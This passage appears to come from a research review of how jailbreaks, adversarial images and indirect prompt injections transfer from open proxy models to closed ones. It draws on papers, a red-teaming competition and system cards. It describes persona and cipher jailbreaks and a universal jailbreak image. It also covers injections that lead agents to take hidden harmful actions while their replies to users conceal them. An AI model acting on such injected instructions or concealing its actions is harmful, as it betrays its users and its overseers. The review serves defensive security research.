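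Newer models show no steady improvement. GPT-5.4 resisted better than GPT-4o, but Claude 4.7 did worse than Claude 4.6. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the previous paper, reached 67.2% on GPT-5.4, 69.6% on GPT-5.5 and 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8. In August 2026 the team tested five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and averaged 66.7%.

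Success rates on open targets predicted which attacks would work best on closed ones. Both papers compared eight methods on six open and six closed models, and in both, the methods ranked by average success in the same order on closed models as on open ones. The rates were lower on closed models. Jia and colleagues' method averaged 86.3% on the open models and 75.0% on the closed ones, while M-Attack averaged 59.2% and 34.8%.

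The papers are a much poorer guide to which closed model is most vulnerable. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested M-Attack on two of the models that Jia and colleagues had used:

| M-Attack's success on | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 1,000 pairs, threshold 0.5 | 30.9% | 42.5% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 100 pairs, threshold 0.3 | 81% | 9% |

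The order is reversed by a margin far too large to be chance. A looser threshold can only raise a rate, so it can't account for the 9% on Claude. Details such as the choice of proxies or how the pictures are handled probably matter more than either paper indicates.

Claude also looks less resistant under Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's own method. The method uses an open model's answers to questions about partly covered versions of a photograph to find which regions matter most, and concentrates the changes there. Without querying the closed models beforehand, it succeeded on 93% of pairs with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers put the same questions to the closed model itself, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%. The open model's answers were therefore nearly as useful as the target's own, and with only 100 pairs, the gains of 4 to 6 points could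 partly be noise. When the researchers removed this guidance, the rate on Claude fell to 19%, so resistance to one attack is again weak evidence of resistance to a better one.

### Misdescription and harmful compliance

In one of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's examples, the attack makes a model describe a photograph of a bird as a rusty metal object lying partly in water. The model misidentifies the picture, but it still does what the user asked. Unlike a jailbreak, the attack doesn't have to overcome a refusal, because models are allowed to describe pictures. Claude 4.7's 76.5% misdescription rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a picture could get the model to comply with harmful requests.

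The two attacks also differ technically. To cause a misdescription, the attacker has to make the vision encoder process one picture as if it resembled another. Encoders trained on photographs and captions interpret ordinary pictures in largely the same way, so the attacker's goal is much the same for every model. A jailbreak picture has to make the language model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and no ordinary picture has that effect, so the attacker has none to imitate. The misdescription attacks also use a new image for each pair of pictures, while Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image that would work for every harmful request. Gupta and colleagues mention that narrower image attacks had transferred before, and say it remains unclear which of these differences is decisive.

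Misdescription can still be dangerous when someone acts on the model's account of a picture, and Wang and colleagues mention self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as examples. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that the failure also extends beyond captions, to a test in which closed models had to judge whether a picture and a text matched. The test used altered pairs made on a small open model. The attack succeeded on 72.4% of pairs with GPT-4.1-mini, 49.5% with GPT-5-mini and 34.6% with GPT-5-nano.

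These results limit how far one can take the idea that pictures act like changes to a representation. The attackers changed pixels, and the changes also worked on closed models with unknown encoders and projectors. Since adversarial images can transfer, the null result needs an explanation specific to jailbreaks.

### A universal jailbreak picture

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to overturn the null result. They used one open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as a proxy to search for a single picture that they then used for every harmful request. The search restricted what the picture could look like and required it to work under random shifts, rotations and changes of size. It also rewarded answers for having the right meaning rather than matching an exact wording.

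The attack adds some text to each request as well, so the proper comparison is with that text alone. On a standard set of harmful requests, the success rates on four open targets were:

| Open target | Added text only | Added text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 91.2% | 92.9% |

LLaVA has the highest rate in the table, but the picture added almost nothing there because the text was enough. The picture made a large difference on the other three targets, including GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer than the proxy. Image jailbreaks can therefore transfer between open models that aren't nearly identical, contrary to a broad reading of the null result. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this, suggesting that tighter constraints on the picture might succeed where adding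 more proxies had failed.

The constrained search tended to produce letter-like shapes. Cui and colleagues argue that these shapes transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures. If so, this picture works through something the models share, like the misdescription attacks, while the earlier jailbreak pictures relied on patterns specific to one model.

They also credit a smoother loss landscape over the pixels, the property that helped attacks transfer between image classifiers. When they went back to the usual loss, which is low only for an exact wording, average success on the four targets fell from 57.6% to 40.2%. The landscape does look smoother in their plots of the new loss. But the new loss is also low for a wider range of harmful answers, which could improve transfer by itself, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

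The closed models responded much less. For these tests the researchers left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid being banned by the providers, which helps explain why the models often complied even without an attack:

| Closed model | No attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
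| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Judging by the percentages, each model received about 50 requests. With so few, none of the increases on the three small models is clearly larger than chance would produce, though compliance rose on all three, and some of the effect may come from the added text. On GPT-5 the increase would be a single request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often when attacked. A paper that gave only the right-hand column could have reported a success rate of 20 to 26% on two leading closed models, although the attack achieved essentially nothing. The null result no longer holds for open models in general. The evidence for the strongest closed models tested is thin, but the null result still holds for them.

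Cui and colleagues blame the size of their proxy, which they believe is at least ten times smaller than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger proxy and worsened with a larger target. However, those tests used proxies of only 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest target had 32 billion. The leading closed models probably also have more thorough safety training and additional filters, either of which could produce the same result. Repeating the search on an open model such as InternVL3-78B, which Wang and colleagues used as a target, would test whether size is the main obstacle.

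## Similarity of internal representations across twenty open models

Gupta and colleagues found that attacks on a model's internal representations can transfer when two models already represent things in similar ways. Similarity may also matter for ordinary text jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried to predict whether a jailbreak would transfer based on how well it works on the proxy and how similar the proxy's representations are to the target's.

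### Measuring strength and similarity

The researchers tested 20 open chat models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: seven from Llama, seven from Gemma and six from Qwen. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (a refusal, or nothing useful) to 1 (full help with the harmful request).

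A jailbreak's strength on the proxy is the mean of its ten scores. On the target, a jailbreak counts as successful if its highest score is at least 0.5. Three answers scoring 1 and seven scoring 0 would therefore give a strength of 0.3 on the proxy but count as a success on the target. This is a strict test of the target, since one answer scoring 0.5 or higher is enough. Sampling several answers was important because the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1 for nearly one prompt in five, so a single answer could have made the same prompt look either harmless or completely effective.

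To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its representation of each instruction's last token at a layer four-fifths of the way through the network. A representation is a list of numbers whose length can differ between models, so the lists can't be compared directly. Instead, the researchers found each instruction's 100 nearest neighbors within each model, meaning the other instructions with the closest representations, and counted how many of these neighbors two models had in common.

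Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbor each:

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about bread | Bread recipe | Poem about the sea |
| Poem about the sea | Poem about bread | Poem about bread |

The models differ only on the poem about bread, which A places near another text about bread and B places near another poem. Each model has four links from a prompt to its neighbor. Three links occur in both models, and there are five different links altogether, so

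similarity = links in both models / links in at least one model = 3/5 = 0.6.

Few of the real pairs scored above 0.5, which corresponds to sharing about two-thirds of their neighbors. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that two unrelated sets of representations share, by chance, an average of *k*/(*n* − 1) of their neighbors, where *k* is the number of neighbors and *n* is the number of prompts. With 100 neighbors and 10,000 prompts, that is about 1%.

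Neighbor overlap was a good choice of measure. Some popular alternatives compare the overall arrangement of the representations, and Gröger and colleagues show that these scores rise with the length of the lists even when the representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this and for the number of layers compared, most of the evidence that larger networks become more alike disappeared for those measures, but not for neighbor overlap. Rotation also doesn't change neighbor overlap, so two networks that do the same computation with rotated representations, as in Gupta and colleagues' argument, would get the highest possible score.

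Angell and colleagues compared representations at the layer four-fifths of the way through each model because that layer predicted transfer best, so the relationship between similarity and transfer may be somewhat weaker in models they didn't use to choose the layer.

### How well strength on one model predicts success on another

For each pair of models, the researchers measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the proxy predicted whether it broke the target. They used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that broke the target was stronger on the proxy than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 if strength on the proxy is unrelated to success on the target, and 1 if every successful jailbreak was stronger on the proxy than every unsuccessful one.

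For example, suppose 20 of 100 jailbreaks work on the target. Each jailbreak either works on the proxy or doesn't, and the proxy's results match the target's for 16 of the 20 successes (80%) and 56 of the 80 failures (70%). The AUROC is the average of these two rates, 0.75. Now suppose the target is much safer, so that the same 20 jailbreaks are the only successes among 1,000, and the proxy's results still match 70% of the failures. The AUROC is still 0.75, but 310 jailbreaks now work on the proxy and only 16 of them work on the target, a transfer rate of about 5%. A proxy with a high AUROC is therefore good at separating jailbreaks that work on the target from those that don't, but most jailbreaks that work on the proxy may still fail on the target.

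Twenty models form 190 pairs. For each pair, Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the two directions and plotted it against similarity. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC. Pairs with low similarity varied widely, and some had AUROCs as high as those of the similar pairs. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer.

The relationship was much stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the relationship would be stronger still for the leading closed models.

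Averaging the two directions also hides any asymmetry between them, such as the one Ball and colleagues found for adversarial suffixes. Someone using an open model to predict a closed one needs only the open-to-closed direction, where the result could be poor even if the average is good.

### Similar representations or shared origins

In 57 of the 190 pairs, both models are from the same family. Angell reported that pairs from different families were less similar, and noted that models in one family may share training data or learn from each other's outputs. Similarity might therefore predict transfer partly because it reflects a common origin.

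Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated some of the factors that related models share. They started from billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three random seeds per dataset. They gave every model the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, and calculated how closely these rates agreed between models after correcting for sampling noise.

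| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates across prompts | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

("Reliably" means in at least nine answers out of ten.)

Coming from the same pretraining run made a large difference, while using the same data made little. Even repeating a run with the same data, example order and starting weights gave a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny numerical differences between runs on graphics processors add up during training. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of model pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just their data. The automated judge missed many refusals, but the advantage of sharing a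 run remained when two of the researchers labeled answers from four models by hand.

The correlation of 0.779 between models that share neither run nor data is still fairly high, partly because nearly all models refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request, the advantage of sharing a run grew from 0.210 to 0.525 on the prompts where they could do this. Differences in general difficulty probably also help explain why some dissimilar pairs had a high AUROC, since a proxy can sort jailbreaks quite well just by identifying which ones are strong against almost any model.

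An open model and another company's closed model would normally come from different pretraining runs, so the bottom row of the table is the closest comparison. It is probably too optimistic, because all 150 models had the same design, size and safety training. But large models may be more consistent from run to run than models with a billion parameters. Chang and colleagues published the weights of their safety-trained models, so other researchers could check whether neighbor overlap predicts shared failures better than shared ancestry does.

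### Making the proxy more similar

If similarity causes transfer, making two models more alike should make jailbreaks transfer better between them. Angell and colleagues tested this by training a proxy on the target's answers to harmless instructions. They used three pairs of models, and the two models in each pair came from different families. The training data contained none of the target's answers to harmful requests. They added refusals that the proxy had written before the training, because training on harmless answers alone would have damaged its safeguards.

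In the largest pair, with Gemma 2 27B as the target and Qwen 2.5 14B as the proxy, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the share of common neighbors rose from about 44% to 59%. In the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. The same procedure had almost no effect on two Llama models, perhaps because models from the same family are already about as similar as this kind of training can make them.

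Transfer rose in all three pairs. The researchers measured it by averaging the best-of-ten scores on the target for jailbreaks that were strong on the proxy. For the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, Angell described the gain as perhaps "a little bit marginal", though it was larger in the largest pair. When the researchers searched for new adversarial suffixes on the proxy, the gain was again small in the smallest pair, but the transfer rate rose by roughly half or more in the other two.

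This is better evidence than the correlation alone, but the training changed other things besides similarity. For example, one well-known persona prompt had a strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B and was weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse that prompt too. A change like this raises the transfer rate even if the proxy finds no more of the target's failures. Suppose 100 jailbreaks are strong on the proxy and 40 of them break the target. If training makes the proxy refuse 20 of the other 60, the transfer rate rises from 40% to 50% because there are fewer false alarms, but the proxy still finds the same 40 failures, so its sensitivity has not improved.

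The proxy may have become safer by learning from Llama, or because of the additional training and the refusals mixed into it. When a listener at the talk asked a similar question, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to distinguish between the explanations. Training the proxy on answers from an unrelated model would be a useful control. If transfer to the original target rose just as much, greater similarity to that target could not be the reason. During training, transfer also didn't follow the same curve as similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while a jailbreak's success depends on the whole model.

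Angell, Brinkmann and He wrote in 2025 that the increased similarity "causally improves" transfer. The abstract of the version published at the ICLR machine-learning conference, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), has the more cautious wording "systematically increases transfer". The cautious wording is easier to defend because there were only three pairs and no unrelated teacher for comparison.

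### Persona prompts and ciphers

Angell and colleagues found that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher-based ones. Persona-style prompts use ordinary language to place a harmful request in a role, a story or a seemingly legitimate situation, while cipher-based prompts encode or alter the request's text to disguise it. They argue that persona-style prompts depend on representations of ordinary language that many models share, while ciphers depend on peculiarities of one model. In the talk, Angell added that adversarial suffixes also transferred less well than persona-style prompts.

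A simpler possible explanation for the ciphers is that some models can't decode them. A model has to understand a disguised request before it can give a harmful answer, so a cipher may fail on a second model even if that model's safety training is no better. In one example from Angell, removing the vowels led a model to misunderstand the request and give a harmless answer. If this explanation is right, small open models could be misleading proxies for this kind of attack. A more capable closed model might understand a cipher that the proxy could not, and then either comply or recognize the request and refuse.

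The success of persona prompts is also an average over many prompts. The persona prompt that Qwen learned to refuse was highly effective on only three to six of the 20 models. A researcher who found it on one of those models and expected it to work on the others would have been wrong about most of them. A safer conclusion would be that the other models are probably vulnerable to some persona prompt, though not necessarily the same one.

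Angell also doubted that one mechanism explains every style of jailbreak. Suffixes seem to work by suppressing the refusal direction, while persona prompts may work by creating a conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. Similar representations could make both kinds of jailbreak transfer, but the experiments don't show how.

### Using similarity to predict closed models

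All 20 models were open, so none of these results directly shows that similarity predicts failures in a closed model. Outsiders also can't calculate how similar a closed model is to a proxy, because closed products don't expose their representations. They could still train the proxy on the closed model's answers alone to try to make it more similar, but they couldn't check how much the similarity had increased.

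Even if a developer published the score, it might not help much. High similarity was a sign of strong transfer in these experiments, but at low similarity, transfer could be strong or weak. Pairs from different families tended to have low similarity, though with only three families, it's hard to know how typical this is. If an open model and another company's closed model are like those pairs, their score would often be too low to predict transfer.

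A high similarity score could also be misleading. A listener at the talk pointed out that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way before and after refusal training, yet refuse very different things. Angell and colleagues had deliberately used harmless prompts to keep the similarity measure separate from refusals. Angell argued that this makes the correlation more impressive, but he accepted that one could construct a counterexample. All 20 models had received safety training, so the experiments didn't include a case this extreme. A closed model with unusually thorough safety training might be a milder example of the same problem.

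Flatness wouldn't fill this gap, because it concerns how much distance between two models an attack can tolerate, while similarity concerns the distance itself. In the shifted-peak calculation for image classifiers, similarity would be a rough guide to the shift *d* and flatness to the curvature λ. Strength is more like the height of the peak, since a jailbreak that nearly always works on the proxy can lose some of its effect and still succeed. Angell and colleagues didn't measure anything like λ, so their results don't show which of two equally strong jailbreaks would transfer better to a dissimilar model.

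Researchers can include closed models by comparing answers instead of internal representations. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) sent the same prompts to 82 models from 24 providers, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and treated two models as close if their answers to the same prompts had similar lists. They estimated a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of the models closest to it. Harmless prompts worked about as well for these estimates as a typical category of harmful prompts.

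The method is most useful when researchers can send the new model only a few prompts. With five prompts, combining the estimate from nearby models with the new model's own results reduced the average error by about 5 percentage points compared with using its own results alone. With 50 prompts, the improvement was only about 0.3 points. Helm and colleagues predicted how often a model would fail, not which jailbreaks would work on it. Their method can therefore help rank closed models by vulnerability, but it can't predict whether a particular jailbreak found on an open model will work on a closed one.

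## Prompt injections replayed across thirteen agent models

After a public competition to hijack 13 AI agents, the AI security company Gray Swan directly tested whether prompt injections carry over between models by taking ones that had worked on a particular model and running them on many others. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that attacks that had beaten the most resistant model often worked on the others, but those that had worked on a weak open-weight model never worked on the most resistant one.

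### How the competition worked

The competition lasted three weeks and had a prize fund of $40,000. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The nine closed models were three from the Claude 4.5 family, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two versions of Amazon's Nova. The four open-weight models were Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection.

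In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as checking email or fixing code, and a participant acting as the attacker could insert text in one place the agent would read. Participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the participants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

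An attack normally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a judge model scored the reply from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 7. Nine scenarios used only one of the two checks.

The requirement to hide the attack affects how large the differences between models look. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply. Its attack success rate was therefore 8.5%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5%. Since 24% of its harmful actions passed the check on the reply, it must have taken the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's rate is 17 times as high as Opus's when the attack has to stay hidden, but about 8 times when the action alone counts.

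Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and commented on the paper. But participants saw the models only under random names, so they probably didn't go easier on Claude. Gray Swan also asked providers to turn off any extra filters, so the results apply to the models and not to the products built on them.

### The replay

The researchers selected up to nine successful attacks for each model in each scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models and on two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering. For models that can't process images, they used only the 2,449 attacks that don't require it.

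| Model the attacks had beaten | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | at least 12% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | above 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |
| DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B | 681 | at most 10% for each | mainly on other weak models |

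None of the 276 attacks from Qwen worked on Opus 4.5, and about three worked on Sonnet 4.5. The machine-generated strings that Hofer and colleagues found on the much smaller Qwen3-4B had also transferred poorly to leading closed models. The competition used a proxy with 235 billion parameters and attacks written by people, so a small proxy or machine-generated strings can't fully explain the poor transfer.

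The overall results imply that at most about 4% of the attacks from the other three open-weight models (DeepSeek, Kimi and SecAlign) worked on Opus 4.5, a tighter limit than 10%. Opus failed on 2.5% of all the replayed attacks, or about 67. At least 22 of those attacks came from Opus itself and at least 18 from Sonnet, which leaves at most about 27 from all other sources. The 4% limit assumes that all 27 were among the 681 attacks from the three open-weight models.

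The same attacks from Qwen worked far more often on weaker models, including closed ones. Across the whole replay, Qwen failed on 53% of attacks, Nova 1 Premier on 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 45%. Researchers can therefore learn more from how well a target resists prompt injection than from whether it is closed. Attacks found on Qwen predict failures in Nova 1 Premier reasonably well but in Opus 4.5 very poorly.

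Qwen failed more often than any other model in the replay, yet attacks on it also worked on several models that had failed less often. This makes one common summary of the results too strong. CAISI helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that attacks tend to transfer from robust models to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

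Qwen looks like a much better proxy in the other direction. At least 44% of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on Qwen, so Qwen was fairly sensitive to Opus's known failures even though its transfer rate was zero. But someone with only Qwen would find hundreds of attacks and have no way of telling which, if any, would work on Opus.

Gray Swan published 95 of the attacks on Qwen for other researchers to use. It chose these 95 because they had not worked on any closed model, which made them safer to release. If they fail again on the same closed models, that mostly reflects how Gray Swan selected them. The selection also excluded the attacks that would be most useful for studying transfer from open models to closed ones.

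In an earlier Gray Swan competition, 15–50% of attacks transferred between models, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk by Zou, the lead researcher of the 2023 suffix study. That range doesn't show which way the attacks transferred, and the newer results suggest that the direction can change the rate from zero to more than half.

### Why attacks carry from strong models to weak ones

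Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Attacks on weak models can rely on simpler tricks that better-trained models resist. Dziemian goes further in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), writing that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can "likely crack everything". The matrix doesn't quite support this, because it gives a separate success rate for each model and doesn't show how many of the 44 attacks worked on every model.

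Some asymmetry in transfer is unavoidable when one model fails more often than another. Suppose people try the same 1,000 attacks on two models. The weaker model fails on 100, the stronger one fails on 10, and both fail on 8. Those 8 are 80% of the attacks that work on the stronger model but only 8% of those that work on the weaker one, so the transfer rate is 80% from strong to weak and 8% from weak to strong. When both models face the same attacks, the ratio between the two transfer rates always equals the ratio between the two failure rates.

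This arithmetic doesn't fully explain why none of the 276 successful attacks on Qwen worked on Opus. Since Gemini had the highest success rate in the competition, Qwen's was at most 17 times that of Opus. At least 44% of the successful attacks on Opus also worked on Qwen, so at least 44% / 17, or 2.6%, of those on Qwen should have worked on Opus, which is about seven of the 276. This estimate is rough because participants didn't try the same attacks on every model, but the researchers' explanation could account for the difference.

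Differences between the scenarios could also explain why attacks on Opus 4.5 transferred better than attacks on Qwen. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main part of the competition, and these may have been the scenarios where any model is easy to attack. If so, the attacks on Opus would work well on other models even without exploiting a deeper weakness. The limit of nine attacks per scenario also spread the attacks on Qwen over many scenarios, probably including some where nobody had broken Opus. Comparing attacks from the same scenarios would separate these explanations, but the matrix combines all the scenarios for each model.

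Another possibility, suggested by work on image classifiers, is that some attacks are simply stronger. Fooling a robust classifier takes a large change to the image, which may be more than enough to fool a weak one. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) therefore argues that success rates alone don't show whether the proxy gave the attacker a useful direction for the change. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 image models and found that attacks made on adversarially trained models transferred better than those made on ordinary ones. Researchers can compare image attacks that change the pixels by the same amount, but nobody has a similar measure for the strength of a written instruction. The competition therefore can't show whether the attacks on Opus exploit a different weakness or the usual ones more effectively.

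The researchers replayed each attack only once on each model, so chance affects all the figures. Many attacks failed when repeated on the model where they had first succeeded. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, about the same share as on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen. Unreliable attacks therefore lower success rates throughout the matrix but don't explain why Opus was a better source than Qwen. They also make a transfer rate of 44% more impressive than it looks, because the attacks might have done little better on Opus itself.

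The small samples also make the measured rates uncertain. With 44 attacks, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 75%. No successes in 276 tries is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 1% per try, which could still matter if an attacker can try thousands of times.

The participants' methods may have increased the transfer from strong models to weak ones. They could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, so someone who started with easy models and moved on to harder ones would beat Opus with an attack that had already worked on several others. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only within each combination of model and scenario, so one attack could also enter the replay under more than one model. They acknowledge that reuse may have inflated the transfer rates.

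The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on the skills of a few people. The number of attackers per model seems to matter less. Most models had between 130 and 160, and those with more didn't have clearly higher success rates.

OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, an automated attacker, on an internal copy of the competition. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. The human results therefore understate how vulnerable GPT-5.1 is, even to an attacker with the same access to the conversation. They may also understate how well attacks on open models can transfer, because a participant attacking Qwen could stop at the first trick that worked, while a more capable attacker might use Qwen to develop a stronger attack.

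Except for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models also ran with thinking switched off, so they didn't write out any reasoning before acting. Kimi K2 failed on 30% of the replayed attacks with thinking and 35% without it. A later test by Anthropic found a larger effect in Claude Opus 4.8, where thinking cut an automated attacker's success rate from 17.4% to 7.0%, but almost no effect in Claude Opus 5. Thinking can't explain the contrast between Qwen and Opus 4.5, since both ran without it. But the competition is a less certain guide to deployed agents because they often reason before they act.

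### Attack families that work on many models

The replay tested whether identical attacks transfer. Dziemian and colleagues also looked for families of attacks that differ by only a sentence or a few words. They converted the text of each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that reflects its meaning, linked attacks whose lists were very similar, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. They found five:

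| Family | Attacks | Scenarios | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 21 | 9 |
| B | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 19 | 3 | 9 |

An attack family that worked on nine of the 13 models must have worked on at least five closed ones, because only four were open. This is the best evidence in the competition that open and closed models share weaknesses. It supports the weaker prediction, that the same kind of failure occurs in both.

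The five families contain only 117 attacks, and a model counts as affected if a single attack from the family succeeded against it. Family A could therefore work often on one model and hardly ever on another. Each of the first four families came entirely from one participant, so its spread across models may partly reflect that person's persistence in adapting a favorite idea. Family E came from nine participants, who may have reached the same idea independently or may all have known a published technique.

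In a broader analysis, the researchers sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, ranked them by success rate, and found differences between open and closed models. One strategy was in the top three for GPT models, Claude models and open-weight models. A second was in the top three for both GPT and Claude models, while the open models were more susceptible to strategies that did less well overall. A team that used open models to decide which strategies to test first would probably include the strategy that ranked highly for all three groups, but might spend too much time on others that closed models resist better.

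### Capability and the choice of proxy

The competition gives little support for choosing a proxy by capability, although standard tests make capability easy to compare. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but with so few models the result is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one.

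Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2 and 8.5% of the time on Gemini. Kimi K2, the open model, was the safer of the two, so the usual assumption that an open proxy will overstate a closed model's failures would have been wrong here.

Capability predicted robustness better within a single developer's models than across developers. The attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 16% of the replayed attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the older model's figure includes 344 attacks that participants had developed against it. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. If they are right, the best open models' closeness to the best closed models in capability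 doesn't make them good proxies for closed models' vulnerability to prompt injection.

### Later rounds

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a round in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a test that uses attacks from the first-quarter round, which had 28 new scenarios. The test's developers kept 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models.

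In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the chance that an attacker using this set succeeds at least once:

| Target | One attempt | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Less capable versions of GPT-5.6 did worse, at 30.4% and 43.9% after fifteen attempts. So even attacks chosen because they transfer had very different effects on different closed models. Anthropic doesn't break the results down by the model each attack first beat, so we can't tell whether attacks from open-weight models have become better or worse at predicting closed models' failures. The rates also can't serve as typical transfer rates because of how the attacks were selected, which was the opposite of how Gray Swan chose the 95 attacks on Qwen.

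The Sonnet 5 report warns that results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't comparable with the rest, since participants had developed attacks against those two models. The same problem affects the averages in the original replay, which included attacks developed against the model being tested. At least a third of the replayed attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 had already beaten it before the replay.

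Anthropic also cautions that a model can do well on a fixed set of attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. For example, a single attack from the fixed set worked on Opus 4.8 0.5% of the time, but an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on earlier models succeeded in 7.0% of attempts, and at least once in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the scenarios were different.

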